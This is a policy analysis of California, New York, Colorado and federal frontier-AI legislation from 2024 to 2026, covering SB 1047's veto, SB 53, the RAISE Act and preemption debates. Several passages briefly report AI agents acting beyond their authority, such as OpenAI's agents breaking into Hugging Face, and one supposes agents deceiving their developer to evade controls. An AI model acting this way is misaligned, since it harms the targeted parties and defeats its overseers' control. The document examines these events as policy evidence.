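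Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice, a youth organization that co-sponsored SB 1047, replied that the bill did not make NIST's guidance mandatory (Gandhi, in *Setting the Record Straight*). The final text supports Gandhi, since it required developers only to "consider" such guidance.

Lofgren was right that the tests were immature, and a company can pass a poor test and still release a dangerous model. But her argument about liability was much stronger against "reasonable assurance" than against the amended bill's standard of "reasonable care." Under that standard, a court would have considered whether a company had used the best available methods carefully and how its safety plan compared with its rivals', but the company would not have had to prove that its model was safe.

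The question remains whether to legislate before the science settles. A later California State Assembly analysis quotes the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio led, on this dilemma: early measures may turn out to be useless, but waiting for stronger evidence may leave society unprepared. Lofgren gave more weight to the danger of acting too early, and Wiener to the danger of waiting.

### Present harms and hypothetical ones

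Lofgren also wrote that the bill was "heavily skewed" toward hypothetical existential risks. She wanted attention to misinformation, discrimination, nonconsensual deepfakes, environmental damage and lost jobs, for which there was already ample evidence. Khanna made a similar argument in a statement reproduced in Opportunity Now San Jose's *Silicon Valley Reps*. He agreed that AI needed legislation, but would have started with clear labels on AI-generated products, then stronger privacy rules and antitrust measures. He feared that SB 1047 would be ineffective and punish "individual entrepreneurs and small businesses."

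Few individual entrepreneurs spend $100 million training a model, so Khanna's fear makes sense only if he expected the bill to have indirect effects, such as leading large companies to stop sharing their models with small ones.

Wiener objected to the word "existential." He wrote that the bill concerned "severe and very tangible risks," such as new pathogens and cyberattacks that shut down the power grid or the banks. On present harms, he explained that Congress often combines related proposals in one large bill, whereas Sacramento usually considers them one at a time. He listed nine other AI bills before the legislature, on subjects including deepfakes, election advertising and automated discrimination, and said that some of the companies opposing SB 1047 opposed those too.

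This was a good answer because California could pass both kinds of law, and it largely did. Tony Samp, a lawyer at DLA Piper, counted 17 AI bills that Newsom signed that year, according to Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill*.

### Open models

Some companies, notably Meta, let anyone download their models and change them. Lofgren pointed out that many small firms could use advanced AI only because larger ones had released it this way. She wrote that developers would stop releasing models if they were liable for what strangers did with them. She also objected to "kill switches," arguing that no entrepreneur would build a product on a model that its maker could turn off at any time. A July 2024 federal report had advised against restricting open models for the time being.

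Pelosi referred readers to Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had made a similar case in Fortune. According to CalChamber, the state's chamber of commerce, which also opposed the bill, Li warned that students and academic researchers depend on open models because they lack the computing power of large companies.

The objection to kill switches was based on a misreading of the bill. Wiener replied that developers had to be able to shut down only the models in their own possession, not copies that other people had downloaded. Gandhi added that anyone who spent more than $10 million fine-tuning an open model would take over responsibility for its safety. The bill's final text supports both replies.

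The objection to liability is stronger. The bill would have required developers to assess, before releasing a model, what could happen if someone later modified it, for example by removing its safeguards. Companies that publish their models would have found this standard harder to meet than companies that keep them on their own servers, because they cannot correct a mistake or withdraw a model after publishing it.

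Lofgren conceded that the dangers of open models might justify such caution, but said that "current evidence suggests otherwise," so her argument about open models depended on whether she was right about the evidence.

She and Eshoo also told Rivas that if California restricted an open model, someone in another state could still release it and Californians could download it. They thought controlling the physical tools and materials was a better way to stop people making biological or nuclear weapons. They also worried that if only a few large firms had to comply, those firms would learn to shape the rules in their own favor. Abundance writers see the same danger in licensing, though the bill didn't require licenses and so gave the firms less regulatory power to capture.

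### Would companies leave?

Lofgren warned of "a real risk" that companies would incorporate elsewhere or "simply not release models in California." She cited Meta's recent decision to withhold its latest multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, from the European Union. OpenAI quoted her warning in its letter opposing the bill.

Fortune (2024) reported that Wiener called the threat to leave California a "tired argument." The bill would apply to any covered developer that did business in the state, so a developer could not avoid it by moving its headquarters to Texas. He said that opponents of California's data privacy law had made the same prediction and been wrong. Gandhi quoted AnnaLee Saxenian, a Berkeley scholar of Silicon Valley, who expected that "reasonable regulation that carries a small burden of compliance" would not harm the region.

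These replies deal well with relocation but hardly address the other possibility Lofgren raised, that companies would stop offering their models in California. If moving did not exempt a company from the law, withdrawing its model from the state was the only way to avoid it. Gandhi thought no sensible business would give up the world's fifth-largest economy, but Meta had just held a product back from the European Union, whose economy is several times larger.

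### Should California have waited for Congress?

Lofgren and Eshoo had defended California's privacy laws and its special powers over air pollution against federal preemption. They told Rivas that frontier AI was different, because the federal interest was substantial and only the federal government could negotiate rules with other countries. They also wanted to protect the American lead over China. In Longterm Wiki's *Pelosi Statement in Opposition to California Senate Bill 1047*, Pelosi called the bill "well-intentioned but ill informed" and pointed to Congress's own work on AI, citing a bipartisan House task force led by two Californians, Ted Lieu and Jay Obernolte.

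Wiener replied that, apart from a law to ban TikTok, Congress had passed no major technology legislation "since computers used floppy disks to share data." It had failed on privacy, social media and net neutrality, and California had acted on all three. Gandhi told the members that if they disliked state rules, they could write a federal law to replace them.

Gandhi's point is more damaging. SB 1047 included a clause that it would not apply where federal law preempted it, so signing it would not have prevented Congress from acting later. Vetoing it left California with no such safety requirements if Congress did nothing.

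### Newsom's veto

The Assembly passed the final bill 48 to 16 and the Senate agreed 30 to 9, according to Plural Policy, which tracks state legislation. Newsom vetoed it on September 29.

In his veto message, Newsom (2024) noted that 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies were in California. He mainly objected that the bill covered models based on their cost and computing power. Smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous, he wrote, so the law could give the public "a false sense of security." He also objected that it would apply strict standards to a large model's most basic functions, regardless of whether anyone used the model in a high-risk setting or with sensitive data.

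The criticism of the threshold was sound. From 2027 a state agency could have changed the computing threshold, but the $100 million minimum was in the statute, so officials could not have applied the law to a dangerous model that cost less. The minimum would also have exempted increasingly powerful models as computing got cheaper. If the price of cloud computing halved, a developer could use twice as much before the law applied.

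Newsom's criticism differed from the House members'. They worried about burdens on small developers, but a law that followed his reasoning might cover more of them. He agreed with the members that rules needed a basis in "empirical evidence and science," but he did not mention open models or predict that companies would leave. He rejected the argument that California should defer to Washington, writing that "a California-only approach may well be warranted."

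In *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, a statement from his office, Wiener said Newsom had faulted the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough. He said he would have welcomed the criticism while there was still time to make changes. The veto, he said, left the companies with "no binding restrictions from U.S. policymakers."

### How the predictions held up

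Because Newsom vetoed SB 1047, nobody can directly check how it would have affected open models or California's economy. The nearest test is SB 53, a lighter law that Wiener wrote the following year based on recommendations from experts Newsom had convened. It took effect in January 2026, and no exodus of AI companies has followed.

This counts against the broadest claim, that any frontier safety law would drive the industry out of the state, but it is weak evidence about the effects SB 1047 would have had. SB 53 is a transparency law and does not forbid developers to release a risky model, so it gives them much less reason to leave or withhold a product than SB 1047 would have. It also took effect during an investment boom, when companies had strong reasons to stay near California's researchers and investors whatever the law required.

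The argument that the risks were hypothetical has weakened since 2024, when Lofgren could fairly write that there was little scientific evidence of mass casualties from advanced models. Two years later, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face. The break-in fell far short of a critical harm as SB 1047 defined it, but the bill's reportable incidents included a model acting on its own in ways that no user had requested, if this demonstrably raised the risk of a critical harm. OpenAI might have had to report the break-in to the attorney general within 72 hours.

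On the day of the veto, Lofgren said that "Congress and the Administration are both moving on AI governance" (House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto* (2024)). Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, soon urged Lofgren and her colleagues to act on that statement by passing national whistleblower protections similar to those they had praised in SB 1047 (MacKenzie, in *ARI Urges California Members to Lead on AI Following SB 1047 Veto*). California enacted its own whistleblower protections in SB 53.

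Congress did act on one of the present harms Lofgren had listed. The Take It Down Act, which became law in May 2025, made it a crime to publish intimate images of people, including deepfakes, without their consent. But Congress produced only proposals on catastrophic risks. In November 2025, Matsui was still warning that blocking state laws would leave people "without any meaningful federal alternative."

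Lieu and Obernolte, who led the task force that Pelosi had praised, later took opposite sides on the Obernolte and Trahan draft. Peters, who had signed the 2024 letter, supported it. By early December 2026, Congress had still not enacted a safety law for frontier models. Khanna, who had wanted to start with labels and privacy, was by then proposing federal rules much stricter than SB 1047.

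## How did growth-minded Democratic governors treat state AI laws?

Congress passed no safety law for frontier models, but three growth-minded Democratic governors signed state AI laws. Gavin Newsom of California and Kathy Hochul of New York signed transparency laws for frontier developers after rejecting stricter versions. Jared Polis of Colorado signed a law on discrimination by AI systems, then spent two years trying to postpone or narrow it. Only Polis objected to state AI laws in principle. By late 2026, Newsom and Hochul were reconsidering some of the powers they had rejected.

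### What SB 53 requires

California's SB 53 places its heaviest duties on "large frontier developers," companies that exceed its computing threshold and, together with their affiliates, have more than $500 million in revenue. Companies that exceed only the computing threshold have lighter duties. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) described the bill as "much narrower than its predecessor," SB 1047.

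A large developer must publish and follow a safety framework that explains how the company judges whether a model could cause a catastrophe, how it reduces that risk, how it uses outside evaluators and how it protects unreleased models from theft. A catastrophe means a single incident in which a model contributes to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident counts only if the model gave expert-level help with a weapon such as a pathogen, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded the control of its developer or user.

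SB 53 sets no minimum standard for the framework, so a company could comply by publishing a weak one and following it. But the company must publish and justify any material change within 30 days, and it may not make materially false statements about whether it is following the framework.

With each new frontier model, the developer must publish a report on its intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also include summaries of their risk assessments in the report. Normally every three months, they must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of the risks from models they use internally.

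Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to that office. If the incident puts lives in imminent danger, they have 24 hours to tell the appropriate authority, such as the police. Legislators kept the definition of an incident narrow by limiting several categories to events that hurt someone. A loss of control, for example, counts only if it causes death or injury. The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents would probably not have qualified unless the agents had also deceived OpenAI to get around its controls, in a way that showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

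The whistleblower rules protect employees whose job is to assess or manage these risks, but not contractors. Large developers must give these employees an anonymous way to raise concerns and send them monthly updates on the investigation of those concerns. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, which is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for the smallest company subject to the full set of duties.

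Legislators added some of these limits late in the bill's passage to answer opponents. They raised the revenue threshold from $100 million, dropped independent audits that would have begun in 2030 and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million. Anthropic supported the bill, while two industry groups, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, opposed it.

### Why Newsom signed it

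After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom convened the experts whose report informed SB 53, according to Tech Policy Press' *California Signed a Landmark AI Safety Law. What to Know About SB53*. One of their three leaders was Fei-Fei Li, whose criticism of SB 1047 Nancy Pelosi had cited. In Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025), Li and the other two leaders wrote that the new law moved toward the "trust but verify" principles in their report. Newsom said the law balanced protecting communities with letting the industry thrive.

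Newsom had criticized SB 1047 for using cost and computing power to decide which models to regulate, yet SB 53 keeps the same computing threshold. State officials must recommend updates to the law's definitions every year, but only the legislature can adopt them.

SB 53 differs from SB 1047 far more in its duties than in its threshold. It has no release ban, shutdown requirement or yearly audit. Newsom could evidently accept an imperfect threshold when crossing it had mild consequences.

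Governor Gavin Newsom wanted California to keep the standards in SB 53 even if Washington later adopted weaker ones. In *Governor Newsom's SB-53 Signing Message* (2025), he asked the legislature to align the state's rules with any future federal standard while "maintaining the high bar established by SB 53."

### Newsom's populist turn, and his turn on safety

In February 2026, union leaders from Nevada and other early primary states warned Newsom that he would need to be tougher on AI companies to win their support for a presidential run, according to Bloomberg Law's *Unions From Early Primary States Heap Pressure on Newsom Over AI* (2026). The next month he told Axios, "I'm not a 'doomer,'" and praised OpenAI's Sam Altman as a visionary, though he also called for guardrails.

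By late May, NBC News' *Gavin Newsom takes a populist turn on AI* reported a clear shift. Newsom had ordered state agencies to work with unions, industry and academics on plans to offset AI's effects on workers. He had asked for much more money for antitrust enforcement and hired Rohit Chopra, a former federal consumer-protection chief who had warned about AI's excesses. At a Washington conference on May 19, Newsom said that "the tech genie is not going to go back in the bottle." He also predicted that resentment of billionaires and fear of automation would dominate the next two election cycles, as Russell reported in *Newsom says AI resentment to dominate future elections*.

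Jason Elliott, Newsom's former deputy chief of staff, told NBC News that any politician's position should keep changing because the technology does. That is a reasonable defense, but Newsom also had a political reason to change his position. A poll that month found that 71 percent of Americans, including 77 percent of Democrats, thought AI was developing too fast.

Some critics came from outside the left. *California's AI Contradiction*, from the free-market R Street Institute, accused Newsom of forgetting his own demand for evidence when he signed a March 2026 order on AI companies that sell to the state. The comparison with SB 1047 is weak because the order explored standards for the state's own purchases. A company that disliked the standards could decline to sell to the state government and still do business with everyone else in California.

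None of these measures dealt with catastrophic risk. Newsom changed his position on that after OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face and similar incidents with Anthropic's agents. On September 18, he ordered agencies to recommend ways to require a "kill switch," outside evaluation of models and independent checks on safety frameworks. Some of these ideas came from the bill he had vetoed (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*). He also wanted companies to report "a range of loss-of-control incidents," which would close the gap legislators had left in SB 53 a year earlier. The order did not itself impose a shutoff requirement (CBS News, *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*).

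The recommendations came out on November 18. They would have the state set baseline safety standards for all AI developers and require independent testing during training, development and deployment. Newsroom America's *Newsom Unveils Plan for Emergency AI Shutdown Powers and Mandatory Safety Standards* (2026) reported that they would also let the state order the immediate shutdown of a dangerous model in an emergency and cap recursive self-improvement.

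This goes beyond SB 1047, which left developers to plan when to shut down a model. Covering all developers addresses Newsom's 2024 objection that small models can also be dangerous. But it is harder to reconcile with his other objection, that strict standards should not apply to the most basic uses, unless the baseline turns out to be very light.

The recommendations have no legal force, and Newsom leaves office in January 2027. His successor, Xavier Becerra, promised to move quickly on legislation, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). Newsom therefore gets credit for proposing the powers without having to decide when to use them.

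### How Hochul rewrote the RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. Two Democrats, State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assembly Member Alex Bores, sponsored it. The bill was closer to SB 1047 than to SB 53. The law firm Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) lists a ban on releasing models that posed "an unreasonable risk of critical harm," annual outside audits, and penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

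A New York governor can renegotiate a bill after the legislature has passed it. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* explains that the governor and legislative leaders may agree on changes called "chapter amendments." The governor then signs the original bill, and the legislature passes the changes the following year.

Hochul used this power to replace almost all of the RAISE Act. On December 9, 2025, she sent back a draft that crossed out the bill's text and replaced it with wording nearly identical to SB 53, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025). AI companies and startups had been urging her to follow California's law. Andrews, in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, also attributed the changes to industry pressure on a bill whose sponsors wanted stronger rules.

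Hochul's explanation, in her December 19 signing memo, was that the bill placed "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity" (quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). Asking for specificity was fair, since a company needs to know when a risk becomes unreasonable. But her draft removed the ban when it could have defined "unreasonable risk" more closely.

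Matching California was a second reason for the change, and the trade group Tech:NYC praised the coordination (Samuels, in *Tech:NYC Statement Following the Signing of the RAISE Act*). A common form and common definitions save companies money, but they don't explain why New York's requirements had to be as lenient as California's. A developer that met the stricter New York bill could have met SB 53 as well.

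The sponsors first reached a stalemate with Hochul and then won some things back. City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) describes the final bargain:

- Companies must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, and must do so even if they only reasonably believe that one has occurred. Hochul had proposed California's 15 days and reports of confirmed incidents only.
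- Safety plans must describe in detail how a company "handles" its risks. Hochul's draft asked how the company "approaches" them.
- A new office supervises the law. Cooley adds that it can write further rules, which California's regulator cannot, and that large developers must register with it and pay for its work.

The final law dropped the release ban, the audits and the plan to select companies by what they spent on computing. It uses the $500 million revenue test instead, so it can miss a startup that has raised billions from investors but sells little. City & State reported that the original test would also have covered lower-revenue Chinese developers. The legislature also dropped the bill's special protections for whistleblowers, which leaves New York weaker than California on that point. Gounardes still called the result "the strongest law in the country," and Bores said it proved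 that SB 53 was "not the ceiling on AI safety."

Hochul signed the amendments on March 27, 2026, and the law takes effect on January 1, 2027.

### Hochul's plans to extend it

Hochul began talking about strengthening the act before it had taken effect. On September 21, 2026, she named Marc Gilman, a technology lawyer, as deputy director and first full-time employee of the new office. The office will report each year on the safety of frontier models and recommend changes to the act. Spangler (2026), in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, reported that she said the state might look into a kill switch and called President Trump's approach to AI an "abdication of responsibility of epic proportions." Edwards (2026), in *Governor Hochul Now Thinks NY May Need a 'Kill Switch' for AI*, called this a "significant about-face."

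In November, Hochul established a small state center to research whether AI systems are safe and whether people can manipulate them, according to CBS News' *Gov. Hochul establishes New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research*. She has also said that AI regulation will be a main topic of her next State of the State address (Wilson, 2026, *AI regulation will be a key topic in State of the State*). Despite her reversal, she has so far not published a bill to restore the release ban or the audits.

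### Polis and Colorado's discrimination law

Polis has the clearest abundance record of the three. He started internet companies before entering politics, and as governor he signed laws that allow more apartments near transit and more backyard homes. He also signed SB 24-205, the Colorado AI Act, on May 17, 2024.

The law applies to AI that makes, or plays a substantial part in making, a "consequential decision" about someone's job, education, loan, housing, insurance, health care, legal services or access to government services. It is not a frontier safety law and has no computing threshold. It could cover a small firm's program for ranking job applications, but it would not cover a frontier model that nobody used for such decisions.

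Developers had to use reasonable care to protect people from discrimination by their systems, document the systems' limits for customers, and tell the attorney general about discrimination they discovered. Businesses that used the systems, such as employers and banks, had to assess the systems' effects every year, tell people that AI was involved, give reasons for an unfavorable decision, and offer a chance to correct wrong data and appeal. Small employers were exempt from some of these duties.

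The attorney general could seek up to $20,000 per violation under the state's consumer-protection law, and each affected consumer can count as a separate violation. In principle, a company that violated the law by using a screening tool on 1,000 applicants could owe $20 million, far more than SB 53's maximum for a single violation.

In his signing letter, Polis told legislators that he worried about the burden on the state's technology companies and about a patchwork of state laws, and that he would prefer a federal approach. He also objected that the act regulated discriminatory results regardless of intent, and he asked legislators to revise it before it took effect in February 2026. Civil-rights law already covers unintended discrimination in some areas, such as hiring, so the principle was less novel than he implied. But the paperwork was new, and it applied to thousands of businesses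 that had never built an AI system.

The legislature failed to agree on a revision in its 2025 session. Polis called a special session that August, and legislators settled for delaying the law's start date to June 30, 2026. Earlier that year, he had disagreed with most Democratic officials by supporting the proposed federal moratorium on state AI laws, which could have blocked the law he had signed.

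Elon Musk's company xAI sued on April 9, 2026, to stop Colorado from enforcing the act. Two weeks later the Justice Department joined the case against the state, and Colorado's attorney general agreed the same day to pause enforcement. The court fully blocked enforcement three days after that. Andy Jung of the advocacy group TechFreedom described these events for the Washington Legal Foundation in June 2026 and counts the result as the first win for the department's new task force against state AI laws. The win came quickly and with the state's cooperation, so it is weak evidence of how a contested case would end.

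Legislators then advanced a bill to repeal the act and replace it with a narrower one. On June 22, Jung wrote that he expected Polis to sign it.

### What the laws demand of a developer

| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act as passed (New York) | RAISE Act as amended (New York) | 2024 AI Act (Colorado) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Frontier developers with over $500 million in revenue | Frontier developers with over $100 million in total computing costs | Same as SB 53 | Any developer of AI for consequential decisions |
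| Main duty | Publish and follow a safety framework | Publish and follow a safety protocol | Publish and follow a detailed framework; register and pay a fee | Take reasonable care to prevent discrimination; document the system |
| Limit on release | None | No unreasonable risk of critical harm | None | None |
| Outside audit | None | Yearly | None | None |
| Time to report | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in danger | 72 hours | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are in danger | 90 days after finding discrimination |
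| Maximum penalty per violation | $1 million | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $20,000 |
| Start | January 2026 | Replaced before it started | January 2027 | Court blocked enforcement in April 2026 |

### Liability, breadth and state power

All three governors resisted rules that would have made a company legally responsible for results. In California and New York, these were bans on releasing a model with an unreasonable risk, and in Colorado, a duty to prevent even unintentional discrimination. Newsom and Hochul readily accepted duties to publish and report, which place little burden on a large developer.

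The cost of compliance is a much stronger argument against Colorado's act than against California's SB 53 or New York's RAISE Act. Those two laws place their main duties on a handful of very large companies that already test their models and write safety plans. Colorado's act would have made ordinary employers and lenders assess software they had bought from other companies, which is the kind of burden abundance writers complain about. Many of these firms had no compliance staff.

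Newsom and Hochul never argued that states should not regulate AI. On the day he vetoed SB 1047, Newsom signed a bill requiring the Office of Emergency Services to do more to assess AI threats to critical infrastructure, according to the Governor of California's office (2024). Hochul wanted New York's rules to match California's, which is an argument for making state laws consistent. Polis, by contrast, preferred a federal rule from the start and was willing to suspend state laws before Congress had written one.

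Hochul still considers how broadly an AI bill applies. On November 20, 2026, she vetoed a bill to make generative AI systems warn users that their answers may be inaccurate. Two legislators had proposed it after Meta's AI invented sexual harassment allegations against them and several colleagues, and it had passed almost unanimously. Trade groups representing OpenAI and Meta lobbied against it. Hochul objected to its "inflexible one-size-fits-all approach," which would have covered fiction and art (Campbell 2026, *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings*). Within days she signed a much stricter but much narrower law, a five-year ban on selling toys with AI chatbots.

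The governors' stated reasons may not be their only ones. Newsom was preparing for a likely presidential campaign, and Hochul made her September announcement six weeks before an election. But the hacking incidents had given both governors better evidence of danger than they had when they rejected the stricter bills. Polis never had to decide on a frontier safety bill like theirs, so his opposition to the Colorado act is weak evidence of what he would have done with SB 1047.

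## What federal AI law did they want, and should it override the states?

The growth-minded House Democrats who worked on AI law agreed that Congress should regulate frontier models, but they disagreed about how much state authority to give up in return. In June 2026 they argued publicly over the Obernolte and Trahan draft, formally the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. The draft would have made much of California's SB 53 national law in exchange for a three-year limit on state laws.

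### The case for one national rulebook

Companies complain most often about having to follow different rules in different states. California gives frontier developers 15 days to report most critical safety incidents, and New York will give them 72 hours. Illinois's SB 315, passed in 2026, also allows 72 hours and requires outside audits, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Each state can define an incident differently, so a company's lawyers may have to compare definitions during an emergency.

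A company with billions in revenue can afford this, and by meeting the shortest deadline it usually meets the others. Small firms have a better complaint, because California's AB 2013 requires developers of any size to publish summaries of their training data, which gives a startup or an open-source project the same duty as OpenAI. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) cites AB 2013 as an example of a law the draft would displace.

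Trahan and her Republican partner, Obernolte, relied more on the fact that AI's risks "don't stop at state lines," as they wrote in Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence*. A model built in San Francisco could help someone shut down a hospital's computers in Ohio, where patients have no vote on California's safety rules.

Washington can also run a technical program that no state could manage. Bullock (2026), a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, supports this argument in *Congress Should Do Something* with the example of the Illinois audits. The companies will choose and pay their own auditors, and the law gives no agency explicit power to write detailed rules for them, so auditors may compete to be the least troublesome. Bullock also points to California, where Elon Musk's xAI complies with SB 53 by publishing a cursory safety framework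 and the state has no realistic way to demand a better one.

Harm that crosses state lines and the weakness of state agencies are good reasons for a federal law, but Congress could pass one and still let states add to it. Only the cost of complying with different state rules is a reason to stop them, and for frontier developers that cost is small compared with what they spend on training.

### The case for leaving room for the states

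Congress may override state laws and then do nothing itself. Doris Matsui warned of this in November 2025, and Congress's record on privacy gives her warning some weight.

States also learn from one another. SB 53 doesn't require outside audits, but Illinois added that requirement a year later. In July 2026 the Massachusetts Senate went further and voted to require independent evaluators to test the most capable models for catastrophic risk. In *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals*, Mendelsohn (2026) reported that the provision was still stuck in negotiations with the state's House in early December, with the session due to end on January 5. The provision may well fail, since the House version didn't include it. Obernolte and Trahan also benefited from earlier state work. According to Bullock, some of their transparency provisions come almost word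 for word from SB 53.

A federal rule can also be weaker than the state rule it replaces. The Great American AI Act would give a company 15 days to report an incident after discovering it, unless lives were in imminent danger. New York's law would require a report within three days.

Bullock thinks the larger loss would be the laws that states have not yet written. AI policy can change a lot in three years, which is a short time for Congress. In June 2023 no state had a frontier safety law. By June 2026 California and New York had enacted them, and the Illinois legislature had passed one.

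### How to write a preemption clause

Congress can set a floor, which lets states impose stricter rules, or a ceiling, which prevents them from doing so. The federal minimum wage is a floor, and many states require higher pay. A floor would leave in place most of the differences between state laws that companies complain about, so businesses that ask for a single set of rules usually want a ceiling.

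Congress must also decide which activities only the federal government should regulate. The Great American AI Act separates the development of a model from its use. This makes sense because a company builds one model for the whole country, whereas an employer or hospital uses it in a particular place. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), the advocacy group that had pressed Lofgren for whistleblower protections in 2024, concedes the appeal but thinks the division fails in practice. ARI's *How the Great American AI Act Harms Workers, Children, and Civil Rights* (2026) argues that a business offering someone else's model cannot see its training data or change its weights, so only the developer can repair a biased or dangerous model, and states could no longer regulate the developer.

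The group overstates the point a little, since a business can put a filter in front of a model, limit its uses or stop using it. But a filter is a poor substitute for a safe model, and it doesn't prevent harm a model causes inside the developer's own offices.

Preemption can also be permanent or temporary. Dean Ball, the former Trump adviser who spoke at the abundance conference, had drafted a statute, the *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025*, that combined transparency duties for frontier developers with a three-year national "learning period" (Ball, 2025). The Great American AI Act uses the same period. Trahan's office says that an expiry date forces Congress to stay engaged, because lawmakers would have to decide again after seeing how the law worked. The expiry date would also give the companies three years to lobby for an extension.

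### From the moratorium to the White House recommendations

The moratorium in House Republicans' 2025 budget bill would have barred states for ten years from enforcing most laws that limited or regulated AI models, AI systems or automated decisions, while putting almost no federal rules in their place. States could have kept laws that made AI easier to use. Every House Democrat who voted in May opposed the budget bill, but it also cut taxes and Medicaid, so those votes are poor evidence of their views on AI.

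The Senate vote is better evidence. After negotiators shortened the moratorium to five years, Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, forced a separate vote on removing it. Jared Polis, Colorado's Democratic governor, supported the moratorium, but every Senate Democrat, including centrists such as Mark Warner, voted to remove it. Only one Republican voted against removal.

President Trump's executive order of December 2025 directed the Commerce Department to withhold part of the money in a $42.5 billion broadband program from states whose AI laws it considered onerous, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). Democrats and some of Trump's supporters opposed the order, and Colorado's attorney general threatened to sue.

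The same month, House Democrats formed the Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy, co-chaired by Lieu, Foushee and Gottheimer. Zoe Lofgren and Frank Pallone of New Jersey, the senior Democrats on the two committees most concerned with AI, also joined, according to Route Fifty's *New House commission to scrutinize AI's impact on the economy* (2025). This gave Lofgren a formal role in preparing the federal policy that she had told California in 2024 to wait for.

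Pallone's statement at the launch, quoted in the Office of Congresswoman Zoe Lofgren's *Leader Jeffries Announces New House Democratic Commission on AI and Innovation*, shows how the party's position differed from the administration's. He rejected "blanket moratoriums" and wanted Congress to learn from state and local governments as it wrote its own law.

The White House recommendations of March 2026 again asked Congress to override state AI laws. Few Democrats were willing to help. Bullock writes that Obernolte, who had supported the 2025 moratorium, spent months looking for a Democrat to join a bill that included preemption before Trahan agreed. Trahan wrote that the deciding event was Anthropic's April announcement of Mythos, a model with an unprecedented ability to find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems.

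### What the Great American AI Act would have required

Obernolte and Trahan released their 269-page text on June 4, 2026, as a discussion draft, a version that sponsors circulate for comment before introducing a bill. It also covered AI education, retraining and cybersecurity. McGuireWoods' *The Great American AI Act* (2026) advised businesses that most companies using AI would have no duties under the frontier provisions. The main ones, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* and the Future of Privacy Forum, were these:

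- Developers with more than $500 million in revenue would have to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk.
- Those developers would also have to hire a licensed "independent verification organization" within a year, and again every six months, to check whether they were following the plan and whether it was good enough.
- Frontier developers with more than $50 million in revenue would have to publish a report on each new frontier model by the time they released it.
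- They would have to report critical safety incidents to the Commerce Department within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone was in imminent danger of death or serious injury.
- AI companies could not punish employees or contractors for reporting violations of federal AI law.

A violation could cost up to $1 million a day, so a 30-day breach could cost $30 million, or 6 percent of annual revenue for the smallest company subject to the full set of duties. State attorneys general could choose to receive the confidential reports and could enforce the federal rules in court, even if an administration ignored the law.

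The draft would have strengthened SB 53's approach by letting the Commerce Department set a minimum quality for safety plans and letting auditors judge whether the plans reduced the risk. It would also have authorized $100 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the small Commerce office in charge, compared with about $15 million now.

Bullock called this the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed, but he found gaps in it. The draft was unclear about what would happen if an auditor found a company's precautions inadequate. Its whistleblower section protected people who reported a crime or other violation, but not employees who reported a serious danger that broke no law. Trahan's office was open to fixing both gaps.

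The draft also made auditors immune from lawsuits over losses caused by a model they had audited. In Illinois, the possibility of such a lawsuit is one of the few things that might deter an auditor from approving everything. Under the federal draft, the deterrent would have had to be the fear of losing a license, so its strength would have depended heavily on whether the Commerce Department was willing to revoke licenses.

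It is also unclear what would have expired after three years. Trahan's summary gives an end date only for the preemption of state laws, but Broadband Breakfast reported that the transparency and audit duties would end too. If that report is right, states would have regained their powers when the federal duties ended.

### Three state laws under the draft

The draft would have overridden any state law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model." It defined development as what a developer does before deployment, including setting training objectives, training and fine-tuning a model, and deciding whether the model is safe enough to deploy. States could still have enforced laws that apply to everyone and rules on the deployment and use of AI, and people would have kept their ordinary right to sue for damages.

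Bullock says no existing preemption law uses the phrase "specifically regulating," and he expects courts to look at what a state law does in practice. In *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012), the Supreme Court considered a California ban on selling certain meat. Federal law prevented the state from regulating slaughterhouses, and the Court found that the sales ban effectively regulated them. By the same reasoning, a state could not avoid the draft's preemption by rewriting a rule about training AI as a rule about selling chatbots.

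**Reporting a frontier incident.** If thieves steal a model during testing, the federal deadline would very probably override New York's 72-hour reporting duty, because the theft happens before deployment. If a released model escapes its operator's control, New York could argue that its duty concerns deployment and so still applies. A court would probably reject this, because the duty comes from the RAISE Act, which is aimed at frontier developers and which Trahan's office lists among the laws the draft would "federalize."

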